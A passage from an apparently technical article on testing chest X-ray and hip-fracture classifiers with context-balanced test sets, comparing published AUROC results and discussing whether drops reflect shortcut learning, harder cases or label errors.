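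To measure how much of the change comes from context, researchers can build a control set with the same positives and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives. The control and balanced sets are then both 50% positive, so a difference in calibration between them can't come from the share of positives. AUROC on the control set should be close to AUROC on the standard set, apart from chance, so comparing the two is also a useful check on the code.

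### What to report

A reader can't judge a drop in AUROC without knowing which scores and cases each figure is based on. Wang and colleagues trained a second image network, ResNet50, and found similar trends. But in the comparison of ResNet50's results, the column for the standard set repeats the figures for the main network, DenseNet121. For pleural effusion, ResNet50's AUROC therefore appears to fall from 0.923 to 0.798 after reweighting, a drop of 0.125. Its AUROC on the standard set, given elsewhere in the study, was 0.832, so the drop was actually 0.034.

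For each finding, a report should include:

- the sources of history and the time cut-off, along with the history-only model's AUROC and calibration
- the number of patients, positives and negatives in each set, how many positives found no close match, and the effective number of cases after reweighting
- the history-only model's AUROC on the balanced set, and the distribution of pre-test probability among its positives and negatives
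- how researchers treated findings that the radiologist did not mention, and whether two images of one patient could form a pair
- the standard, balanced and covariate-adjusted AUROCs of the same model, preferably with the pairwise AUROCs between risk groups
- the difference in AUROC with its confidence interval, the unit of resampling, whether the bootstrap repeated the balancing, and the correction for multiple findings
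- for sensitivity and specificity, whether the threshold was kept or reset
- the share of positives in any set used to measure calibration, Brier scores or precision

The pairwise AUROCs are easy to compute but rarely reported. With four strata there are 16 of them, and a hospital that knows how its patients are distributed across the strata could use them to estimate the model's AUROC on those patients.

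## What balanced tests have found in chest X-rays and hip fractures

Published results on balanced test sets range from a complete collapse in performance to no change. Badgeley and colleagues found both extremes in their 2019 hip-fracture study, which put two image models through the same kind of test.

### Hip fractures

Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from a group of New York hospitals, from 2008 to 2016. Software searched the radiologists' notes for fractures and labeled 779 of the images (3%) positive. The team used about three quarters of the images for training and kept 5,970 for testing, including 207 with fractures.

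For the image model, the researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and used Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognize everyday objects, to convert it into 2,048 numbers. They reduced these to ten principal components, the combinations that vary most from image to image, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

Condensing the images probably affected the result, because the largest differences between hip X-rays have little to do with fractures. The scanner alone explained 59% of the variation in the first component and was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. A thin fracture line changes only a few pixels, so much of the evidence for it may have been lost before the regression began, leaving data that mainly described the equipment. The team also tried to predict 19 facts about the patient and the hospital from the image. Fifteen of these were associated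 with fracture, so a model could do fairly well by detecting only those facts.

On the standard test set, the image model had an AUROC of 0.78, about the same as the patient facts alone (0.79) and well below the hospital facts alone (0.89). Adding the image to the hospital facts did not improve performance.

The team then built matched sets by pairing each fracture image with the most similar remaining image without a fracture. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which combines differences in numbers, such as age, with differences in categories, such as scanner.

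| Test set | Images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Negatives chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient facts | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital facts | 411 | 0.52 |

The set with random negatives is a control. It contains the same fractures as the matched sets and is about the same size, so the later drops in performance can't come simply from discarding cases.

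Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUROC. It dropped significantly only when Badgeley and colleagues also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls. Scanner differences may still explain part of the drop, because matching on symptoms happened to equalize the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. The team suspects that hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different places.

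The model lost most of its apparent skill, even allowing for the uncertainty in the last result. The 95% interval for that result is 0.46 to 0.58, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the formula treats the 411 images as independent, although they come from only 186 patients.

The second model, from Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, had an AUROC of 0.99 both with random negatives and on the fully matched set. They used one network to find the hip joint and crop the image, and another to examine the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Their training set was also twice as large as the first model's, with a higher proportion of fractures (12%) and labels partly checked by hand.

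The Adelaide records contained fewer facts to match on, which made the test easier. But a model with an AUROC of 0.99 ranks only about 1% of pairs wrongly. Even if all those errors were in pairs of patients with equal risk, and such pairs made up only a fifth of the total, the AUROC among them would still be 0.95. A model this accurate has little to gain from context. The collapse in performance in New York is therefore evidence about one rather crude image model, and doesn't show that neural networks in general fail to detect hip fractures.

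Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a clinician who treats the New York image model's score as independent evidence. The table compares this naive combination with a joint model trained on all the data.

| Other data | Without the image | Naive combination | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient facts | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Patient and hospital facts | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The 0.87 is lower than the 0.89 for hospital facts alone, presumably because they come from different kinds of model. The joint model's advantage over the naive combination is statistically significant but small. But AUROC may understate the problem because it isn't affected by whether probabilities are too extreme.

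### Chest X-rays

The image models that Wang and colleagues tested fall between the two hip-fracture models. The table shows the AUROC of their main network, DenseNet121, on the three kinds of test set. An asterisk marks findings whose 95% intervals before and after reweighting don't overlap.

| Finding | Standard | Reweighted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion* | 0.923 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
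| Support devices* | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.833 |
| Edema* | 0.891 | 0.861 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.722 |
| Consolidation | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.641 |
| Cardiomegaly* | 0.811 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Pleural other | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.618 |
| Atelectasis* | 0.801 | 0.775 | 0.695 |
| Lung lesion | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.598 |
| Lung opacity* | 0.749 | 0.721 | 0.665 |
| Pneumonia | 0.707 | 0.692 | 0.624 |
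| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.589 |
| Fracture | 0.681 | 0.655 | 0.606 |
| **Average** | **0.803** | **0.775** | **0.681** |

The model's performance fell significantly on all 13 findings after matching and on six after reweighting, but it stayed above chance on every finding. For example, the model still ranked a patient with pleural effusion above one without it 85% of the time on the matched set and 89% on the reweighted set.

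The six findings with asterisks are also the six most common in the data, so the count of six reflects sample size more than context. "Pleural other" fell by 0.038 after reweighting, more than edema did (0.030), but it had only about 220 positive test images, so its interval is wide. Cardiomegaly had the largest fall after reweighting, at 0.060.

The average fall is 0.027 after reweighting and 0.121 after matching, more than four times as much. Some difference is normal because the matched set contains a larger share of high-risk patients. But only the reweighted falls follow the pattern expected if context were responsible, averaging 0.035 for the five findings that the history-only models predict best and 0.018 for the five they predict worst. The matched falls average 0.135 and 0.114, so they are almost as large for the findings that history predicts poorly.

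The drops in performance on the matched test sets are unlikely to be due to chance. In the 2025 version of the study, Wang and colleagues describe rebuilding the matched set in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples, so at least in that version the confidence intervals account for variation in which negatives were chosen.

### Results by level of risk

Wang and colleagues also divided the test images by pre-test probability and computed the AUROC separately for the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter. The last column shows how far the matched AUROC is below the lowest of these three AUROCs.

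| Finding | Bottom quarter | Middle half | Top quarter | Matched set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural other | 0.837 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.618 | 0.141 |
| Consolidation | 0.854 | 0.800 | 0.778 | 0.641 | 0.137 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.722 | 0.120 |
| Lung lesion | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.598 | 0.097 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.658 | 0.589 | 0.069 |
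| Pneumonia | 0.708 | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.624 | 0.069 |
| Edema | 0.900 | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.749 | 0.063 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.728 | 0.666 | 0.062 |
| Atelectasis | 0.831 | 0.795 | 0.738 | 0.695 | 0.043 |
| Lung opacity | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.692 | 0.665 | 0.027 |
| Support devices | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.025 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.876 | 0.852 | 0.024 |
| Fracture | 0.628 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.606 | 0.022 |

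For every finding except fracture, the model did worse in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter. The difference was significant for seven findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices. The differences for the same seven were also significant when the team took the pre-test probabilities from the bag-of-words models instead, so the pattern doesn't depend on one method of reading the discharge summaries.

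A simpler split gave similar but weaker results. Wang and colleagues searched the earlier summaries for terms related to each finding, such as "effusion" or "pleural fluid", and compared patients with and without a mention. The AUROC was lower with a mention for all 13 findings, but significantly so for only three:

- atelectasis, 0.757 with a mention and 0.831 without
- cardiomegaly, 0.787 and 0.819
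- lung opacity, 0.724 and 0.768

For pleural effusion, the figures were 0.918 and 0.930.

This split is rather crude, because the search counted any mention of a condition, even a statement that the patient did not have it. The patient to whom the history-only model gave a 0.03% chance of effusion counts as having a mention, because the summary said an X-ray "showed no pleural effusion". For edema, the search terms included "heart failure" and "edema" itself, which doctors often write to record that it is absent. The published specificities imply that roughly nine in ten edema-negative images came from patients with a mention, so the comparison group is small and its results are uncertain.

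### A consistency check on the matched results

The matched AUROC is below the AUROC of all three risk groups for all 13 findings, and for 11 of them its 95% interval doesn't overlap with that of the lowest group. The same is true of the second network, ResNet50, for all 12 findings that Wang and colleagues divided by risk. This suggests that matching did more than remove the advantage of knowing the history. If that were its only effect, the matched AUROC should be close to the AUROC among patients with similar histories, and not far below that of every risk group.

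Two ordinary effects could produce a gap like this. One is the noise from a shift in scores between risk groups. For pneumothorax, a single threshold wrongly flagged 2.6% of negatives in the bottom quarter of risk and 11.4% in the top quarter, which suggests a shift of about 0.7 standard deviations. Even if every pair in the matched set compared a patient from the bottom quarter with one from the top, this would lower the AUROC by only about 0.03, while the actual gap is 0.12.

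A quarter of the patients is also a broad group, and the matched set may contain a disproportionate share of the most suspicious histories within it. If those patients' X-rays are especially hard to read, the matched AUROC could fall below the figure for the whole quarter. For consolidation, however, the AUROC falls only from 0.854 in the bottom quarter to 0.778 in the top one. Matching also keeps positives from all levels of risk, so the X-rays of the few patients with the most suspicious histories would have to be extraordinarily hard to read to bring the matched AUROC down to 0.641.

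Equal pre-test probability therefore explains only a small part of the drop in performance on the matched sets. The rest is most likely due to how the negatives were selected, in particular the inclusion of repeated X-rays from one admission. Consistent with this, the four largest gaps are all for findings present in about 4% of images or fewer. A patient with a rare finding on one X-ray often has several others without it, and these can fill much of a small matched set. Fracture is an exception, perhaps because the model's performance on it was already so weak that it had less room to fall.

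Rerunning the test with one image per patient would resolve this. Until then, the reweighted figures are the better guide to how much the link between history and label contributed to the AUROC on these data.

### Errors in the published tables

The reweighted figures for ResNet50 need a correction first, because the printed comparison uses DenseNet121's AUROCs for the standard set.

| Average fall in AUROC | After reweighting | After matching |
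|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.027 | 0.121 |
| ResNet50, as printed | 0.100 | 0.182 |
| ResNet50, corrected | 0.025 | 0.107 |

With the correct figures, the weaker and stronger networks depend on context to nearly the same degree, although the printed figures make the weaker one seem far more dependent. The correction makes the main result more convincing, because it no longer varies with the choice of network.

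The seven overall sensitivities that lie outside the range of their risk groups are harder to correct. Those for cardiomegaly (0.638) and support devices are too high, while those for consolidation, enlarged cardiomediastinum, fracture, pneumonia and pneumothorax are too low.

Other figures for cardiomegaly also suggest that models were mixed up. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 0.638 at 95% specificity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, but the reported AUROC is 0.811. The image model's Brier skill score is 0.490 on the standard set but only 0.084 to 0.142 within the risk groups. The overall score also reflects how well a model tells the risk groups apart, but patient history predicts cardiomegaly much too weakly for that to explain the gap.

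DenseNet121's AUROCs, by contrast, are consistent wherever the study repeats them, so nothing suggests that the error affects the main results. The sensitivities and skill scores for the three test sets deserve less trust until Wang and colleagues correct or explain them.

### Balancing race and age instead of history

Some kinds of balancing do not lower AUROC, even for the same type of network and the same database. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on the Boston X-rays and on CheXpert, another large public collection. To learn why such models behave differently for different groups of patients, they drew test cases at random, with replacement, so that White, Asian and Black patients appeared equally often, with similar ages and the same share of positives.

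Across both databases, both sexes and the two labels that the team studied, no group's AUROC changed by more than 0.02. For pleural effusion in the Boston data, the AUROC stayed at 0.89 among White patients, fell from 0.90 to 0.88 among Asian patients and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 among Black patients.

The networks may still use context. An AUROC computed for Black patients alone compares them only with each other, so a link between race and disease could not have raised it, and removing that link by giving every race the same share of positives should not lower it. The resampling also made the races similar in age, but within each race the ill patients could still be older than the healthy ones. In a context-balanced set, the positives and negatives must be similar in context, such as age.

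Resampling did change the error rates at a fixed threshold. Glocker and colleagues chose thresholds at which the model wrongly flagged 20% of all negatives. In the Boston data, the model gave the label "no finding", meaning an X-ray without abnormalities, to 25% of Black patients and 17% of Asian patients who did have abnormalities. On the resampled set, the gap narrowed to 21% and 19%. These differences matter in practice because a false "no finding" means a sick patient is declared healthy.

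Glocker and colleagues attribute most of the "no finding" differences to the make-up of the test sets. As further evidence, they tested each model on the other database and saw similar differences, although the two groups of training patients were quite different. For pleural effusion, some differences remained after resampling. Among CheXpert patients without an effusion, the network wrongly flagged 18% of Black patients and 21% of White patients. It detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients. Its AUROC was also slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87).

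### Newer models

Wang and colleagues' results come from one hospital and two network designs of the mid-2010s. They also tried BiomedCLIP, a newer model trained on biomedical images paired with text. To avoid testing it on patients it had been trained on, they used it "zero-shot", without further training on the labels. Its average AUROC was only 0.585, and its AUROC for "pleural other" was 0.444, worse than chance. They didn't run a balanced test on BiomedCLIP because it would have revealed little about such a weak model.

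In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) used demographic balancing to test a foundation model, a large network trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The model's developers had trained it on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Glocker's team added three different classifiers to it and tested them on CheXpert patients, resampled for race, age and disease prevalence as before.

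Despite the additional training data, all three models performed worse than an ordinary DenseNet-121, an older network, and their performance differed more between groups. The team measured performance as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For pleural effusion, this was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. The test set was balanced, so unequal ages or disease rates can't explain these differences.

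A more recent study uses matching to ask why a model needs information about age and sex. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tested three chest X-ray models, including RAD-DINO, a foundation model adapted to chest X-rays, and two versions of DINOv2, which learned from everyday photographs. The test has four steps:

1. Convert each X-ray into a list of numbers with the foundation model, and train a simple classifier on these numbers to detect the disease.
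2. Remove the directions in the numbers that correspond to age and sex, retrain the classifier, and record the loss in AUROC.
3. Pair each positive patient with a negative patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, and repeat the first two steps on the pairs alone.
4. Subtract the loss that occurs when the ages and sexes are shuffled between patients, since removing any two directions can cost a little accuracy.

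If age and sex help a model only because they predict the disease in the data, removing them should not hurt its performance once they no longer predict it. Removing them should still hurt performance if the disease changes the image in the same way as aging does. Sharma used 1,496 patients with cardiomegaly, 3,033 with effusion and 8,000 with no finding from NIH ChestX-ray14, the public collection in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the problem with chest drains. The ill patients were about five years older on average.

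Before matching, removing age and sex lowered the AUROC by 0.013 to 0.026. For effusion, matching on age alone removed about 95% of this drop. For cardiomegaly, a drop of 0.002 to 0.008 remained in nearly all of 20 repeated matchings, but matching on sex as well removed it. Sharma concludes that the models used age and sex as shortcuts for both diseases.

A test may find nothing because it is too insensitive, so Sharma also added an artificial disease signal along the age direction. The test detected it in all ten matchings, with an effect of 0.010 for a weak signal and 0.024 for a stronger one. It cannot detect effects below 0.005.

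Sharma's result shows what a newly trained classifier can get from the foundation model's numbers, not how a finished diagnostic model performs on a balanced set. Age and sex are also only a small part of a patient's history, and matching on those two alone barely affected the New York hip-fracture model. Nobody appears to have published a test that balances a foundation model's cases on the full clinical history.

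## What a large drop implies about shortcuts

It takes several steps of reasoning, one of them weak, to conclude from a large drop in performance on a balanced set that the model had been relying on traces of the patient's history instead of signs of the disease.

### From a lower AUROC to a shortcut

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. In the balanced set, positives and negatives have the same distribution of pre-test probability.
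2. The model's AUROC is lower on this set than on the standard set, by more than chance would explain.
3. Apart from the balance itself, nothing makes the cases in the balanced set harder to classify.
4. So part of the standard AUROC depended on the link between history and label.
5. An image model can benefit from that link only by recovering the history from features that are not signs of the disease.
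6. So the model uses shortcuts.

Researchers can check the balance with a history-only model and use the bootstrap to check whether chance explains the drop. Premise 3 is doubtful for the matched chest X-rays, where the choice of negatives probably lowered the AUROC. It is more likely to hold for reweighting, which by design keeps the same mix of images within each combination of label and pre-test probability.

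If premises 1 to 3 hold, step 4 follows mathematically. Write S for the model's score, Y for the label and C for the pre-test probability. Suppose the score depended on the label alone:

P(S | Y, C) = P(S | Y)

If a model's scores did not vary with pre-test probability among patients with the same label, a positive would outrank a negative equally often whichever risk groups they came from, and changing the mix of pairs would not change the AUROC. A real drop on a correctly weighted set therefore means that the scores do vary in this way.

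Premise 5 is the weak one, because high-risk patients could also score higher if something in their lungs resembles the disease, or if they have the disease and the label is wrong.

### How the published claim changed

In the 2025 version of their study, Wang and colleagues described the matched set as one "where this shortcut does not exist". They concluded that much of the models' apparent ability "may stem from correlates of context rather than direct diagnostic cues", but discussed no other explanation. The limitations they listed were the single hospital, the single language model used to encode the summaries, and the exclusion of patients without earlier admissions.

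The 2026 version presents two hypotheses. The models may infer the history from the image, or the X-rays of high-risk patients may be harder to read. The analysis "cannot rule out" the second hypothesis.

The 2025 version had already reported that the models did worse on high-risk patients, which is evidence for the second hypothesis. Wang and colleagues treated this as a separate finding about which patients the models are most reliable for. But matching raises the share of high-risk patients among the negatives, so the same weakness could lower the matched AUROC. The test can support the revised claim, which is weaker than the original.

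### Four explanations for the same drop

The original explanation was that the model infers the patient's history from the image. It could do this from pacemakers, the appearance of the bones, or the patient's position. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, with the beam entering from behind. Those too ill to stand have the X-ray taken from the front, often in bed. A model that recognizes the position can therefore roughly estimate how ill the patient is.

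Alternatively, high-risk negatives may look ill on their X-rays. Someone who has had several effusions may have a thickened lung lining or a trace of old fluid, which the radiologist recognizes as unchanged and doesn't report as a new effusion. Other diseases can also affect the effusion score. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that added a single disease to X-rays without abnormal findings. In all the diagnostic models tested, this changed the scores for every other disease. For example, adding edema changed the score for hernia. The paper attributes this to shortcut learning, although the software may have added more than the one disease. In a balanced test, a high-risk negative could get a high effusion score because the X-ray shows heart failure, which isn't an effusion but is more than a trace of the patient's history.

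A third possibility is that negative labels are wrong more often in sick patients, whose frequent reports may leave out findings that haven't changed. Suppose a model responds only to the disease and ranks truly ill patients above truly healthy ones 90% of the time, and that 5% of the low-risk negatives and 20% of the high-risk negatives among the 2,000 patients are really ill. Although the model uses no shortcut, its AUROC would fall from 0.86 on the standard set to 0.85 after reweighting and 0.83 after matching.

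Finally, the matching procedure may have changed the cases in some way unrelated to risk, for example by including repeated X-rays from one admission.

### Two models that no AUROC can tell apart

One of the models for the 2,000 patients responded to both disease and risk group, each of which raised its score by 1.19 standard deviations. Two quite different models could produce these scores:

| Patients | Average score | Seen by a model that uses pacemakers | Seen by a model that mistakes scars for fluid |
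|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk negatives | 0 | Neither fluid nor pacemaker | Neither fluid nor scars |
| High-risk negatives | 1.19 | Pacemaker | Scars |
| Low-risk positives | 1.19 | Fluid | Fluid |
| High-risk positives | 2.38 | Fluid and pacemaker | Fluid and scars |

If the scores also have the same spread, the two models have the same AUROC for every pairwise comparison and on any matched or reweighted set, and the same sensitivity at any threshold. A larger test set would only estimate these values more precisely.

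A very low figure for low-risk positives against high-risk negatives still suggests a shortcut. If scars looked exactly like new disease, the figure would be 0.50. A figure far below 0.50 means that healthy patients with bad histories usually score higher than ill patients with clean ones, which is hard to explain by resemblance alone.

Kina and Petersen (2026) deliberately produced such a result in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. They trained a network on X-rays selected so that 75% of pneumothorax cases had a chest drain and 75% of the other cases had none. The AUROC was 0.995 for distinguishing pneumothorax cases with drains from other cases without them, but 0.226 for distinguishing pneumothorax cases without drains from other cases with them. Wang and colleagues do not report the corresponding comparison between risk groups.

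### Tests that could separate the explanations

Telling the explanations apart requires more information than the score, the label and the pre-test probability. The table shows what three of the explanations predict. It omits another, a change in the case mix, which would show up if the test were repeated with one image per patient.

| Test | The model infers the history | High-risk negatives look ill | Negative labels are wrong |
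|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists read the balanced set | They do about as well as on the standard set | They do worse too | They reject many labels |
| Experts re-examine high-risk negatives | The images look clear | They find old or minor disease | Many become positives, and the drop shrinks |
| Researchers mask devices | High-risk negatives score lower | Little change | Little change |
| Researchers mask the region where the disease appears | High-risk negatives still score higher than low-risk ones | The difference mostly disappears | The difference mostly disappears |
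| A network predicts pre-test probability from images of negatives | It succeeds even without the diseased region | It needs that region | It needs that region |
| Independence test of score and history, given the label | Dependence | Dependence | Dependence, until experts correct the labels |
| Retraining on balanced data | Clear improvement on the balanced set | Some improvement, if the network learns to recognize scars | Little improvement |

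No single test can establish why performance dropped, because several explanations could each account for part of the drop. For example, a high-risk patient may have both a pacemaker and a scarred lung.

### Radiologists as a comparison

If radiologists who see only the images also do worse on the balanced set, the images are probably harder. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison on a context-balanced set. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes a suitable format, in which radiologists answer yes or no for each X-ray and rate their confidence, without seeing the label or any model's answer. But its "balanced" set has equal numbers of positives and negatives without matching their histories. The beam entered from the front in 83 of the 100 positives and 64 of the 100 negatives, so the patient's position still helps predict the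 label.

The study would need about 200 negatives from each group, for each finding, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in radiologists' specificity from 90% in low-risk patients to 80% in high-risk ones. The labels partly reflect the history, so a radiologist who doesn't know it may disagree with them for that reason alone. Having each radiologist read the images once without the history and once with it would show how much this matters.

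Relabeling takes less work. Rafferty and colleagues had two radiologists check 120 images from the Boston database, 20 for each of six labels. One radiologist accepted 52% of the labels and the other accepted 59%. For pneumothorax, the figures were only 30% and 40%. In most of the disputed cases, the original report supported the radiologists, so the errors often came from the labeling software. The radiologists also disagreed with each other about 24 images. In 19 of them, one accepted the disease label while the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease, which suggests some of the images are hard to read.

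Most of this concerns false positives, whereas the balanced test depends especially on missed disease among high-risk patients labeled negative. The closest evidence comes from 20 images labeled "no finding". One radiologist rejected three of those labels and the other rejected four. The sample is tiny, and these should be the healthiest patients in the database. An audit of a few hundred high-risk negatives would be much more informative.

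### Masking and editing the image

*Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested masking on PadChest, a large collection of Spanish X-rays. The researchers trained networks on full images, on images of the lungs alone and on images with the lungs removed. Removing only the exact outline of the lungs might leave their shape visible, so in some versions they blacked out a rectangle covering the lungs. Networks trained and tested on images with this rectangle blacked out still had AUROCs of at least 0.74 for all five findings. The patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the beam direction gave AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the finding.

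The networks trained on full images also did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, for all five findings. This is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it looks, because some of the disease lies outside the lung mask, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart between them. When Sourget and colleagues widened the visible area by 50 pixels, in images 512 pixels across, performance came close to that on full images. A sharply cut-out lung is also unlike anything in the training images.

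The same method gave a different result on photographs of the eye. Networks trained to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, scored 0.68 on full images but 0.44 when a rectangle covered the part of the nerve that doctors examine. Masking therefore doesn't always make a network appear to use shortcuts.

However, *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that removing everything outside a loose outline of the lungs did not significantly change the average AUROC, so the network apparently did not need the rest of the image. It may still have used shortcuts, because a chest drain or pacemaker wire can lie inside a loose outline. Some shortcuts have no visible location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites brain-scan classifiers that used patients' sex and race, although people could not see the relevant cues.

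Editing an image avoids the black rectangle. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built software that redraws an X-ray as though the beam had come from the other side. They trained ten effusion classifiers on data in which the link between effusion and beam direction ranged from absent to very strong. Changing only the beam direction altered the prediction in 11% of cases for the classifier trained without a link and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest link. On real images, the AUROC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it did not clearly reveal the shortcut.

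The software's edits may have altered some effusions too, because after it changed the direction, a separate classifier gave the original effusion label for only 73% of images. Correlations can also mislead a classifier into inferring a device from an effusion. *PRISM* (2025) reports that a classifier continued to detect medical devices after the software had erased them, probably because devices and effusions often occur together.

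*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) provides some of the best evidence for telling a shortcut apart from a difference in difficulty. It tested models on small pneumothoraces with and without a chest drain. With a simple classifier on top of each frozen model, most models did well on images with a drain, but none did better than guessing on images without one. When the models had to outline the collapsed area, they did poorly in both groups. Even after further training, the best model had a Dice score (a measure of overlap, where 1 is perfect) of 0.25 with a drain and 0.31 without. The drain therefore helped the models predict the label without making the disease easier to find.

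### Testing for independence

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduces the "partial confounder test" for the dependence that a drop reveals. Its null hypothesis is that the score and the confound are independent given the true outcome. The test repeatedly shuffles the confound in a way that preserves its relation to the outcome but breaks any further relation to the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the shuffled confound explains the score at least as well as the original does.

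For a context-balanced test, the confound is the pre-test probability. With a yes-or-no label, a simple permutation test shuffles the pre-test probabilities among the positives and separately among the negatives. Researchers should keep each patient's images together, or repeated X-rays will make the p-value too small.

Spisak also describes a "full confounder test", whose null hypothesis is that the confound completely explains the model's success. Its p-value is easy to misread. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, which applies both tests, explains that a small p-value in the partial test indicates a link between prediction and confound, while a small p-value in the full test indicates that the confound doesn't entirely drive the model, so a model can easily have small p-values in both.

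In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test nearly always detected a confound that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With more than 20,000 images, it would detect dependence too weak to matter, so researchers should also report the strength of the dependence. The test produced too many false positives when the data were extremely skewed. Pre-test probabilities for rare findings can be very skewed, but the simple shuffling within each label avoids the excess false positives.

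For edema, the score fairly clearly depends on history given the label, because the image model of Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged far more high-risk negatives than low-risk ones. The test can't show why. Researchers could learn more by having radiologists first grade each image for the amount of disease, old or new, and then testing whether the score is independent of history given the grade. If old scars explained the higher scores, the dependence should largely disappear. If it remained, the more likely explanation would be that the model infers history from the image.

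Researchers could also train a network to predict pre-test probability from the images of negatives, with the lungs and their surroundings masked, and then check whether the diagnostic model's scores rise with the network's predictions. This check is needed because an image can contain information that the diagnostic model doesn't use. Restricting the check to negatives whose lungs look clear to experts would largely rule out old disease and wrong labels as explanations for any rise.

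### Retraining and recalibration

If a model relied on history only because history predicted the label in the training data, training on balanced data should reduce that reliance. Xing and colleagues tested a similar fix by adding training images edited to reverse the beam direction. When the link between beam direction and label was strongest, changing the direction altered 11.5% of this model's predictions, compared with 59% for a model trained without the edited images. Ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and rotating the images, did not keep the reliance this low.

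Improvement after retraining on a balanced set doesn't prove that the network had used a shortcut, because training on more high-risk negatives may also teach it to tell scars from fluid. A shortcut is still possible if performance doesn't improve, since the balanced set may contain too few informative cases.

Kina and Petersen show that a drop can also make a network look worse than it is. They argue that a network trained in the usual way learns how common the disease is in each group. If half of the training cases are positive, a drain in their data changes the odds of pneumothorax from 1 to 3 into 3 to 1, a ninefold difference that has nothing to do with the look of the lung. To remove it, they recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as though the disease were equally common in both groups:

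new odds = old odds × (odds at the common prevalence ÷ odds at the group's prevalence)

After recalibration, both AUROCs were 0.73, up from an average of 0.61. The network had therefore learned something about the collapsed lung, but its response to the drain had masked what it learned. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data worked less well. The test used 100 images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

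Hospitals could also recalibrate the model's scores using pre-test probability if they know it for each patient. But recalibration would help just as much if old scars had raised the scores of high-risk patients, so its success is weak evidence about the cause of the drop.

### Why a small drop doesn't clear a model

Balancing a test set can remove only the context that researchers have measured, so if records are incomplete, a model can rely heavily on history without a large drop in AUROC. The AUROC also can't fall much if history hardly predicts a finding at the test hospital, even if the model responds strongly to history.

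The shortcut may also lie outside the patient's notes. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that reads the hospital code stamped in the corner of each X-ray. Such a model performs well on familiar data but fails without warning at a new hospital. Discharge summaries are unlikely to mention the stamp, so the model would keep much of its advantage on a test set balanced using those summaries.

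The choice of scanner can have the same effect. In the PadChest test data that Pedersen and colleagues used, 78 of the 82 pneumothorax cases came from one manufacturer's machines, but only about half of the negatives did. A model that recognized only the manufacturer would have an AUROC of 0.73. The manufacturer should be easy to recognize, because images from the other manufacturer carry a letter "R".

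Rafferty and colleagues trained a network to identify which of four public collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. They also trained disease classifiers on one collection and tested them on the others. DenseNet161, for example, had an average AUROC of 0.88 on the Boston images but only 0.48 to 0.50 on the other three collections.

Site-specific shortcuts could cause such a large drop, but they may not fully explain it. DenseNet161 scored 0.49 on PadChest, while ResNet101, trained on the same Boston images, scored 0.86. A gap that large between two fairly similar networks might also come from differences in how each collection's images were processed. An external test, like a balanced test, can therefore show that something is wrong without identifying the cause.

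### When using context is legitimate

Even if a model infers the patient's history, that may be useful. Suppose software sorts overnight X-rays so that a radiologist reads the most urgent first, and nobody consults the patients' notes before the sorting. If people with pacemakers are more likely to have fluid around the lungs, moving their X-rays up the queue will on average get ill patients seen sooner. Radiologists also use the history, so a model's use of it is not a good enough reason to object to the model.

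The objection is that the link between context and disease may change. Compare the model for the 2,000 patients that responds to both disease and risk group with one that responds equally well to the disease but ignores the risk group:

| Hospital | Uses both | Uses the disease only |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients are more often ill (50% against 10%) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Both groups are equally often ill (30%) | 0.76 | 0.80 |
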